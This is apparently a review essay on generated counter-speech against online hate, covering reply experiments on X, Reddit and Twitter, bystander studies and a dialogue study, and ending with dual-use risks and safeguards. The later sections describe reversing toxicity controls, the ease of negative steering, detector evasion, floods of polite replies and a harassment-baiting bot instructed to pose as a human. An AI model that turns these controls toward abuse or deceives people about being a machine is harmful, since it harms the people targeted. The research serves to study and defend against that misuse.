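The experiment behind the 2024 null results had a detection limit of 0.17 SD, which is 4 or 5 percentage points when 7 percent of users delete their post without any reply. It would probably have missed a rise from 7 to 9 percent, which would be worth having. The deletion rate was 0.6 points higher with prewritten warnings than with no reply, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the warnings could have been mildly harmful or quite useful. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely but can't distinguish a small one from none.

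### Explanations for the conflict

Limited statistical power alone doesn't explain why empathy increased deletions in one experiment and seemed to reduce them in the other, but the wording of the replies may. The 2021 example names the group that the post hurts, while none of the five prewritten empathy replies from 2024 names anyone. One urges the user to "promote empathy in every interaction" and expresses hope for a kinder world, and the other four are similar. Both experiments label their replies as empathy, but a general appeal to kindness gives the author of the Norland post no reason to think about a Norlander.

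Bär and colleagues suggest that the platform had changed. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and users of X may now expect fewer consequences for abuse. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that hate speech there rose by 50 percent after the takeover. These changes could well weaken any reply, but they don't explain the results for warnings as well. Warnings should have lost the most force if users expected fewer consequences, yet they were the only replies that seemed to work.

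The posts also differed. Hangartner and colleagues replied to xenophobic or racist messages, whereas the keywords used in 2024 included "nazi" and "parasite". The published examples include a post calling Joe Biden a Nazi and another calling a named billionaire investor a parasite. Llama 3 answered the latter with a warning about "potential legal repercussions", which is a strange response to such an insult and may have annoyed more people than it made reconsider.

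Another plausible explanation is that recipients of the generated replies recognised a machine's style and resented being lectured by it. But recipients were not asked whether they suspected this, and the explanation can't account for the prewritten empathetic replies, which also did badly.

The two kinds of warning also differ simply in what they say. The prewritten ones appeal to self-interest, with lines such as "Protect your future self by taking a moment to reflect". Llama 3 was instructed to explain why the post was harmful before warning its author, so its replies typically begin with an accusation and end with the consequences. People may have reacted to the accusation, to the tailoring or to the fact that a machine wrote the reply. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because no group received tailored replies written by people or generic ones written by a model.

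### A follow-up with more specific appeals

Several of the researchers behind the 2021 experiment ran another between November 2021 and January 2022, before Twitter changed hands. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, analysed 2,102 users, mostly in the United States, who had posted xenophobic tweets. They tested three ways of getting the author to see the other side, all human-written:

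- Imagining being a member of the group and reading the tweet.
- Remembering a time when someone attacked the author on Twitter, and comparing the two.
- Hearing about a friend or colleague from the group who has received such tweets.

Another group received plain disapproval, such as a message telling the author not to use such language, and a control group of 632 received nothing.

In the control group, which received no reply, 5.1 percent of users deleted their tweet. Of those who received one of the three kinds of perspective reply, 8.7 percent did, an increase of 0.14 SD (p = 0.003) that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Of those who received a disapproving reply, 6.6 percent did, which was not significantly different from the control group. This experiment is the best support for the 2021 finding because it confirms the effect on deletion with new users and somewhat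 different messages.

The practical effect is modest, at 3.6 percentage points, or about one extra deletion for every 28 replies. The share of xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks fell from 0.6 to 0.3 percent, but such tweets were so rare that the fall was not statistically significant. Remembering an attack on oneself did slightly better than the other two approaches on several outcomes, but with fewer than 400 users in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.2 SD.

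The researchers classified 418 answers to their replies. Only 13 were apologetic, 225 were neutral, and 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account that had replied. A counter-speaker who judged success by these answers would probably give up, even though the replies were increasing deletions.

These results leave out some of the most abusive users. Twitter suspended 253 of the 2,441 users during the four weeks, and Gennaro and colleagues excluded them because their tweets were no longer available. They also counted a later tweet as xenophobic only if it contained a word from their list and Perspective gave it at least a 50 percent chance of being severely toxic. A polite tweet claiming that foreigners are born dishonest would not have counted.

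### How many people a small effect requires

A trial in Nigeria suggests how many participants are needed to measure small effects with confidence. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, studied 73,136 X users who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate at least twice. For 20 weeks, the researchers paid for advertisements in which Nigerian celebrities spoke against it in a 42-second video. The videos were not replies to anyone, so the trial is evidence about a cheaper alternative to counter-speech in the narrow sense.

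Users assigned to the campaign posted or shared 2.5 percent less hate than the control group (p = 0.032). Only 46 percent of the campaign group received an advertisement, so the effect on those who did was about 5.5 percent. About three quarters of the reduction lasted through the following four months. With half as many users, a result this size might well not have been statistically significant.

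The campaign may have worked partly by making people post less in general. Total posts fell by 4.6 percent, more than hate posts did, although the difference was not significant. The effect was clearest among people who had posted relatively little hate, and there was no significant reduction among users with an above-average share of hateful posts.

Jahani and colleagues also report a much larger indirect effect. They looked at 400 accounts outside the trial whose posts the participants had often shared. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience assigned to the campaign, participants shared 2.9 percent less of its hateful content. From this they calculate an average reduction of about 53 percent. This estimate is much less certain than the 2.5 percent figure because they got it by multiplying a small measured effect per percentage point by the full extent of exposure.

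### Replies inside hate groups

Experiments on this scale are expensive, and researchers can't easily run them inside communities devoted to hate. Hickey and colleagues instead used old data from 104 hateful forums on Reddit. They looked at newcomers whose first comment contained hate speech and checked whether those people later posted in another thread of the same forum.

They used Llama 3.3 70B to label the replies, then formed 16,513 sets of three similar newcomers: one who had received counter-speech, one who had received some other reply, and one who had received none. They matched the newcomers on 13 features, including the meaning of the comment, how busy the thread was and the user's earlier activity. Counter-speech lowered a newcomer's chance of returning by 2.0 percentage points, while a hateful reply raised it by 3.1 points.

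The finding is encouraging because counter-speakers are outnumbered in these forums. Hickey and colleagues suggest that many newcomers are only trying out hateful ideas and are easily put off. But matching can't rule out every difference between people who attract counter-speech and people who don't. About one in five replies labelled as counter-speech was something else, which would tend to hide part of any real effect. A newcomer who doesn't come back may have had second thoughts or may have found a forum where nobody objects.

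Much of the real counter-speech was rude. Its average toxicity score was 88 percent higher than that of other non-hateful replies in the same forums, even after the researchers removed quotations and common slurs. They found no sign that toxicity made counter-speech better or worse at keeping newcomers away. When they kept only the toxic replies, they estimated a 12.7-point rise in the chance of returning, but the wide margin of error included a small fall. With only the non-toxic replies, the 2.0-point reduction remained. Toxic counter-speech also drew more toxic answers in the same thread. Polite replies thus seem to achieve at least as much while drawing less toxicity in response, which is the best behavioural argument so far for controlling toxicity in generated replies.

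People still sometimes quote the opposite conclusion. Lee's *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit*, a 2024 press release from the Information Sciences Institute, reported that polite replies did almost nothing and that hostile ones made people about 10 percent more likely to leave. It covered 25 forums and apparently described an earlier version of the same research. The newer analysis covers four times as many forums and should replace it. The reversal also suggests that such results can depend heavily on the sample and on the program that labels the replies.

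*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* reports broadly similar results from more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years, starting in 2015. Simple opinions without insults were followed by the least hate and toxicity, even when they contained no facts. Sarcasm could also help, especially where organised extremist groups were active. If this holds up, an operator may not need a well-researched rebuttal for every post. But people choose how to reply, and may save plain disagreement for threads that were already calmer.

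### Bystanders

Likes give some evidence about bystanders' behaviour. In Gennaro and colleagues' experiment, xenophobic tweets received an average of 1.98 likes without a reply and 0.91 after a perspective reply (p = 0.040, or 0.080 after correction). They counted deleted tweets as having no likes, but the additional deletions would explain less than a tenth of the fall unless those tweets were unusually popular. Shares also fell, but not significantly. The fall in likes may be real, and for an operator writing mainly for bystanders, it matters at least as much as deletions.

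Survey experiments measure what bystanders say they would do. Jia and Schumann (2025), in *Tackling Hate Speech Online*, showed 246 adults in Britain a Twitter thread with an anti-Chinese reply. Four groups also saw someone answer that reply, either by educating its author, calling on others to step in, changing the subject or insulting the author. Participants then rated how likely they were to respond in each of eight ways, such as reporting the tweet, comforting the target or ignoring the thread.

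Changing the subject was the only type of reply that made a significant difference, raising readers' intention to ignore the thread from 3.62 to 4.16 out of 5 (p = 0.007). Readers may have taken it as a sign that the abuse wasn't serious. This result is a reason to be wary of the bland, evasive replies that language models often produce, although a vague appeal to respect is not quite the same as changing the subject.

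The other results are weak evidence of no effect. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than roughly 0.6 SD, which is three times the effect of empathy on deletions in 2021. About half of the bystanders (124 of 246) described themselves as Chinese or partly Chinese. They belonged to the group under attack and may have reacted quite differently from other readers.

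Wang and colleagues tested more directly how machine replies affect bystanders. They built a copy of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, with a bot called Civilbot that was labelled as part of the platform. They recruited 52 young adults, mostly students, who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet. Each participant read eight hateful posts, each with a GPT-5 reply that used a different strategy.

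Participants found the bot moderately credible (3.33 out of 5) but didn't think it gave strong reasons (2.84). Their confidence and willingness to speak up rose only slightly after they read its replies. The reply's strategy affected how highly participants rated it but had no significant effect on either, so here too a better-rated reply didn't necessarily do more. Since every participant saw a bot reply to every post, the small rise might also have come from answering the same questions twice.

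The interviews suggest that opposite effects cancelled out in the averages. A good reply gave some participants an argument to build on, but others stayed silent because they felt the bot had already said what was needed and they could just press "like". A poor reply discouraged some participants, who thought that if the machine couldn't answer the post, neither could they, and it provoked others into correcting it. An NGO that wants more people to speak up should therefore count the human replies in a thread before and after it introduces a bot.

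Some people found the bot's expressions of solidarity empty. One participant said, "I don't care who it stands with; it's just typing words." The support strategy may therefore lose more of its effect than other strategies when readers know a machine wrote the reply, even though it is among the easiest for a model to imitate.

### Conversations with people who agreed to talk

Language models have had more success at changing beliefs in long conversations. In ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that opposes antisemitism, researchers recruited 1,224 adults in the United States who believed at least one of six such theories. Each participant described the belief, gave the evidence for it and rated their confidence. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

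- A conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, tried to talk them out of the belief.
- A conversation with the same model about working from home.
- A short statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments.

The conversation about the theory substantially reduced belief compared with the other two groups. It also improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had started with unfavourable ones. The statement in the third group resembles the denouncing replies common in counter-speech datasets, so the result favours giving reasons over merely labelling a claim. The result also counts against one of Benesch and colleagues' reasons for discouraging fact-checking, which was that facts are useless with committed believers.

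However, these participants' situation differed greatly from that of the author of the Norland post. They had agreed to take part and knew that somebody wanted to discuss their views. They had written down their own evidence, so the model could answer the points that mattered to them. They could raise objections and get answers without losing face in front of an audience. A stranger on X gets 30 or 40 unrequested words in public and can ignore or mock them. Even if the model's arguments are equally good, far fewer of them will persuade the stranger.

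The study also measured a different outcome. Participants rated their own belief, and some may have lowered the rating out of politeness or because they could tell what the study was about. These ratings do not show whether participants went on to post less hate. The study is better evidence for inviting people into a conversation, perhaps through a link in a public reply, than for the public reply itself. Perhaps few people who post hate would accept the invitation, and those who did would probably be the most open to persuasion.

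### A field test that could separate the explanations

An experiment on generated replies could avoid the main ambiguity of the 2024 study by separately varying who writes the replies and whether they are tailored to the post. People would write half the replies and a model the other half, and half of each set would be tailored and half generic. A control group would get no reply. All the replies should use the same strategy, name the group attacked and be similar in length, so that the experiment doesn't end up comparing, for example, an accusation with career advice.

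This design uses participants efficiently because every reply helps answer both questions. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between human and machine authors requires about 785 users in each of the four reply groups, or 3,140 in all. Comparing just one of those groups with silence requires about 1,570 users in each. Testing whether tailoring improves human replies more than machine replies requires about 3,140 users per group for a difference of the same size. Good records of users' earlier posts would reduce all these numbers, and would halve them if the records predicted half the variation in the outcome.

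Few NGOs could reach that many people alone, but several could pool their results if they used the same replies and outcomes. They would need to choose one main outcome in advance, such as deletion within two weeks, and report the others as secondary. An organisation that can't run a full trial could still randomly choose which eligible posts to answer in weeks when it has too few operators to answer them all. That costs nothing and builds up a fair comparison over a year or two.

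Tracking the people who post abuse would still leave out the people they attack. To study this second group, researchers could show volunteers from it a thread with no reply, a human reply or a generated one, then ask whether they felt threatened, whether they felt supported and whether they would stay in the discussion. Because the study exposes volunteers to abuse directed at them, they should know beforehand what they will read and be able to stop at any point.

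## Misuse of the same controls, and safeguards on release and use

A controller that makes replies less hostile can usually make them more hostile too, so developers who publish one have to consider how others might misuse it. Even a tool that writes only polite replies can do harm if someone uses it against people who have said nothing hateful.

### Why a control works in both directions

Steering depends on a comparison between two kinds of text. A controller that has learned to tell polite wording from rude wording can rank every possible next word between those extremes, and an operator can use the same ranking to steer towards either one. In a harmless example, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered a language model towards or away from a trait by changing one number while the model played simple economic games, such as deciding how much money to share.

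A toxicity controller also has to learn from toxic text to recognise what to avoid. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of material from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25 percent of the training data. Without steering, models trained on more 4chan posts wrote more toxic text, but they were also better at recognising toxicity. Steering then worked better on them, so up to a point their steered output was less toxic than that of models trained only on clean text.

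Keeping abusive text out of the training data may therefore make the control less effective as well as harder to misuse. The component that most needs protecting is the one trained mainly on abusive text, such as the anti-expert in DExperts.

### Negative steering was easier than positive steering

Liu and colleagues used DExperts to steer sentiment, a much less dangerous attribute than toxicity, in both directions. They trained one small model on about 4,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,000 negative ones, then reversed the steering without changing its strength. They tested it on 2,500 openings that plain GPT-2 always continued negatively, 2,500 that it almost always continued positively, and 5,000 that could go either way. The table gives the share of continuations with the intended tone.

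| Opening | Intended tone | Plain GPT-2 | GeDi | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Positive | 0% | 27% | 36% |
| Positive | Negative | 1% | 60% | 64% |
| Neutral | Positive | 50% | 86% | 94% |
| Neutral | Negative | 50% | 91% | 96% |

From neutral openings, steering toward positive and toward negative text worked almost equally well. When the steering had to work against the opening, turning positive openings negative worked better than the reverse, and GeDi showed the same difference. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is easier to derail a positive text than to make a negative one positive, though they add that readers may find the negative endings unexpected. If this also holds for replies, counter-speech, which has to stay civil after a hostile post, is harder to generate than a hostile reply to a civil post.

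The 64 percent figure does not estimate how often steering would produce abuse, because a bad film review is not hate speech. The classifier that scored the results was also trained on the same collection of reviews as the two small models, which probably inflated the scores in both directions. *PERSONA* (2026), which steers personality traits through activations, also reports unequal effects for certain traits, so developers should measure each direction separately.

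Steering a model away from one tone doesn't necessarily produce the opposite tone. When Liu and colleagues steered using only a model of the unwanted tone, at a lower strength, just 4 percent of continuations had the intended tone when the opening was negative, and 6 percent when it was positive.

### What developers have said about misuse

Liu and colleagues state that any controllable detoxification method carries a risk of dual use, meaning that the same technology can serve harmful ends, such as generating hateful text automatically. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that MaRCo could turn harmless text toxic, and condemn that use. *DESTEIN* (2024), another detoxification method, comes with a similar warning.

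Others are less worried. Saglam and Kalogerias believe that a reversed version of TIDE would not be meaningfully useful to a malicious user, because the method targets models that only continue text. *DiffuDetox* (2023), which presents a rewriting system, treats misuse as hypothetical and recommends investigating how well such misuse would work. None of these statements reports a test of this.

The CounterGeDi preprint (Saha et al.) doesn't discuss dual use, even though the system has a control for anger. Its ethics statement covers only the quality of the replies and the need for human involvement, which doesn't protect against a dishonest operator.

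### Hateful text written to improve detectors

Generating hateful text can also serve a legitimate purpose. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built the *ToxiGen* dataset to help classifiers recognise prejudice that contains no slurs and stop flagging every mention of a minority. They used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 groups, half intended to be toxic and half to be harmless. They balanced the two halves for each group so that a classifier could not do well simply by reacting to the group's name.

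Hartvigsen and colleagues found that training a classifier called HateBERT on the dataset improved its detection of hateful statements in three collections of human-written text. They measured the probability that the classifier would score a random hateful statement above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. This rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on one collection, from 0.60 to 0.67 on another and from 0.47 to 0.66 on the third.

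They released the code, the dataset and two trained classifiers. They admitted that other people could misuse the methods to spread hate, but argued that ignoring the risk would not remove it. The release helps detection, but this doesn't settle whether every part had to be public, because most classifier developers need the labelled statements more than the program that generated them.

### How much the methods add for an abuser

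Someone who wants to produce abuse can already download a capable open-weight model, so the question is how much a steering method adds.

*ToxiGen* suggests that control methods add little to what plain prompting can do to produce toxic text. Plain prompting produced 95 percent of its statements, and a control method produced the rest. In sets of equal size, the two kinds were about equally useful for training HateBERT to recognise human-written hate. Given toxic prompts, GPT-3 produced toxic text without the control, and when Hartvigsen and colleagues used the control to guide it away from toxicity, human ratings of toxicity fell from 3.75 to 2.97 out of 5.

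Later evidence also suggests that abusers have easier options. For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used simple prompts to collect text about 34 groups from six language models. They describe a custom version of ChatGPT named "Hate" that somebody had published in OpenAI's store. They also describe GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a 4chan board. Ordinary training and automatic posting were enough for its bots to post 15,000 messages in one day, about a tenth of that day's total on the platform.

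Steering also has the same drawbacks for an abuser as for an NGO, and a prompt now often does the job better.

One reason to take the risk seriously is that detectors may miss generated hate speech. Shen and colleagues tested eight hate speech detectors and found that some did much worse on text from newer models. Perspective's F1 score fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5's output to 0.621 on GPT-4's. False alarms explain part of this drop. Fifty-three percent of GPT-4's harmless samples contained swearing, and Perspective classified only 46 percent of GPT-4's harmless text correctly, compared with 82 percent for GPT-3.5. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that more hate gets through. A separate test is more worrying, because the most effective method of altering hate speech evaded a detector in about 97 percent of attempts.

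An abuser may also use a politeness control without reversing it, to make something like the Norland post more presentable, and the control would then be working exactly as its developer intended.

Counter-speakers are also at risk. Obermaier and colleagues warn that generative AI makes it easy to retaliate against them with personalised memes, deepfakes and floods of comments. Even mediocre text can frighten someone who receives a hundred messages in an hour. Many people already keep quiet for fear of threats, so a few well-publicised attacks could silence far more people than they target.

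Publishing another general steering method probably adds little to what an abuser with an open model can do. Access to the models and the ability to post automatically matter more. A ready-made component trained on abuse of one group is more of a concern, because it saves an unskilled person work and has few honest users. Nobody seems to have measured the added risk directly by comparing what people can produce with and without such a component. HateBench's figures may not describe current systems, because the newest model it covers is GPT-4 Turbo.

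### Misusing counter-speech itself

Even polite counter-speech can do harm. Suppose a resident posts a lawful opinion about public spending, such as "The council should spend less on housing for new arrivals from Norland." If a campaign group answered with 300 generated replies, each politely explaining why hatred is wrong, the resident might well stop posting, and other readers would struggle to find the real discussion. Obermaier and colleagues warn of such "censorship by noise". A toxicity classifier would not prevent it, because none of the replies is toxic.

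Automatic replies can also wrongly accuse people of hate. Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 comments are hateful, and that a detector finds 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 180 hateful comments and 490 harmless ones, so 73 percent of the replies would go to people whose comments were harmless. People writing in African-American English would be wrongly accused more often, since classifiers flag it more often than white-aligned English. Obermaier and colleagues expect such errors to damage trust in counter-speech as a whole.

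Some false accusations are deliberate. Groups can coordinate to report counter-speakers for hate speech, using the tools that platforms built to protect counter-speakers. Obermaier and colleagues also warn that authoritarian governments could use detection systems to watch dissidents.

A recent experiment with automated baiting is harder to judge. Marcus Hutchins, a British security expert who helped stop the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, built a program that argues with people who harass him online. According to Tech Times UK's *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (2026), Hutchins checked the history of accounts that left nasty comments and put apparent serial harassers on a watchlist. A language model on his own computer answered their later comments automatically. Its instructions were to pose as a calm, confident human and be "as annoying as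 possible while still keeping them engaged".

Hutchins argues that harassers who get no answer move on to people whom the abuse hurts more. During a three-day test, one person reportedly spent about 20 minutes a day arguing with the program, and made the account private after Hutchins revealed that the replies were automated. Another argued with the program under the post in which Hutchins explained what it was.

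The test doesn't show that anyone else received less abuse. The harassers may have spent extra time online, and every reply gave them another reason to post hostile messages where bystanders could read them. The aim is also nearly the opposite of counter-speech's, since the program succeeds when the abuse continues.

Hutchins at least checked each account by hand. According to Tech Times UK, social media users have asked him to share the code. Another user could fill the watchlist with journalists, political opponents or a former partner. That would make the program a tool for harassment without any change to the model, and its output would probably contain very little rude language.

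### Safeguards and their costs

No safeguard covers all these cases, and most of them cost honest users something.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding components trained on abuse | Easy reuse by unskilled people | Other researchers can't repeat the work exactly | Skilled people can build their own |
| Access terms | Casual misuse, and anonymous use of a hosted tool | Paperwork, and records of who uses the tool | Hard to enforce after a download |
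| Human approval before posting | False accusations, invented facts and replies that miss the point | Staff time and exposure to abuse | Tired people approve without reading |
| Disclosure | Deception about who is speaking | Readers may take the reply less seriously | Dishonest users won't disclose |
| Rate limits | Flooding a person or thread | Slower response when hate surges | Users can spread replies over many accounts |
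| Independent audits | Hidden bias and unreported failures | Money, data access and reading time | They find many problems only afterwards |

Withholding a component makes comparisons less reliable. Liu and colleagues tested GeDi's sentiment control with the models its developers had released, and got slightly worse results when they retrained those models on different reviews. If the original models had been private, readers could not have told whether a poor score came from the method or from the retraining.

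A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the evaluation code and the politeness controls, but share components trained mainly on abuse only with researchers who explain why they need them. A developer could also host these components and return only scores for submitted text. Others could then check the work without receiving a program that writes abuse, although the developer would have to pay for the service and might see sensitive messages.

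Disclosure is awkward because people often rate text as less empathetic when they know a machine helped write it. Obermaier and colleagues leave open how much machine help should require a label. A sensible rule is to label any reply that nobody read before it appeared, and any account that posts automatically. The case for a label is weaker if a counter-speaker has checked, changed and taken responsibility for a draft. An NGO could still describe its use of drafting tools on its website. None of this requires volunteers to reveal their names, and doing so could put them in danger.

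Rate limits are most useful when they count replies received as well as replies sent. With a limit of 100 replies a day per account, 100 accounts could still answer the same person's post. A limit of two generated replies per post, applied by the platform or agreed between NGOs, would prevent this. It would do little harm to counter-speakers, because bystanders rarely need a third generated answer to the same post. However, an organisation might need to raise its overall daily limit quickly during a surge of hate after a terrorist attack.

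Obermaier and colleagues call for regular independent audits that include several groups' perspectives. For an automatic reply system, auditors could randomly sample posted replies and count how many answered something that wasn't hateful. If they found none in 300, the true rate would probably be below 1 percent. They would need separate samples for each dialect and language, because a low average can hide a high rate for a small group. European Union law already requires audits of very large platforms, but Obermaier and colleagues point out that smaller platforms, where hate also flourishes, aren't covered by some of the relevant rules.

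### Suggestion tools and automatic posting

A suggestion tool drafts a reply that a person can edit, post or discard, while an automatic system posts without a person's approval. In a May 2026 report, Obermaier and colleagues favour "machine-in-the-loop" tools, in which the machine supports human judgement.

They do see advantages in automation, such as scale and never losing patience in a long exchange. They also describe a 2021 experiment on two Reddit forums in which a bot answered personal attacks with disapproval, a reminder of social norms or an appeal to empathy, and the share of verbal aggression fell. This is a good reason to test automatic replies in limited settings, but it is one experiment, and Bär and colleagues' later results on X were much less encouraging.

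Accuracy is a further reason for caution, because an automatic system would publish any factual errors under the organisation's name. Obermaier and colleagues cite three experiments in which more than 79,000 participants discussed politics with language models. The models' statements were 81 percent accurate overall, but about a third of the checkable claims from the most persuasive model were false. If each factual claim independently had an 81 percent chance of being right, about 34 percent of replies with two claims would contain at least one error.

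Suggestion tools mostly reach people who already want to respond, and the extra information on the screen can overwhelm users. Users may also accept drafts without much thought, which Obermaier and colleagues call "cognitive loafing". Someone who approves 200 drafts in an hour spends 18 seconds on each, barely enough time to read the post and the reply, let alone check a statistic. An organisation can test for this by occasionally inserting a draft with an obvious error and recording whether anyone catches it. Showing two different drafts or asking the operator to write the first sentence may also help, though both take longer.

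Obermaier and colleagues suggest that a model could help with logical arguments, calming language and pointing out contradictions, while people express empathy and solidarity. This fits with the fact that some of Civilbot's users found a machine's support empty. If they are right, a tool with a "joy" or "sadness" control offers help where human authorship matters most.

Human approval has to cover both the choice of recipient and the wording of the reply. Hutchins chose the recipients but left the wording to the model. A system that sends a fixed, approved message to every comment flagged by a classifier may accuse people falsely, even if the wording is fine. A suggestion tool lets a person make both decisions. An NGO automating part of the work could have the program find possible hate and draft replies overnight, then have an operator confirm the target and the text in the morning. This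 would delay the replies, but the NGO would know whom it was accusing and what it was telling them.
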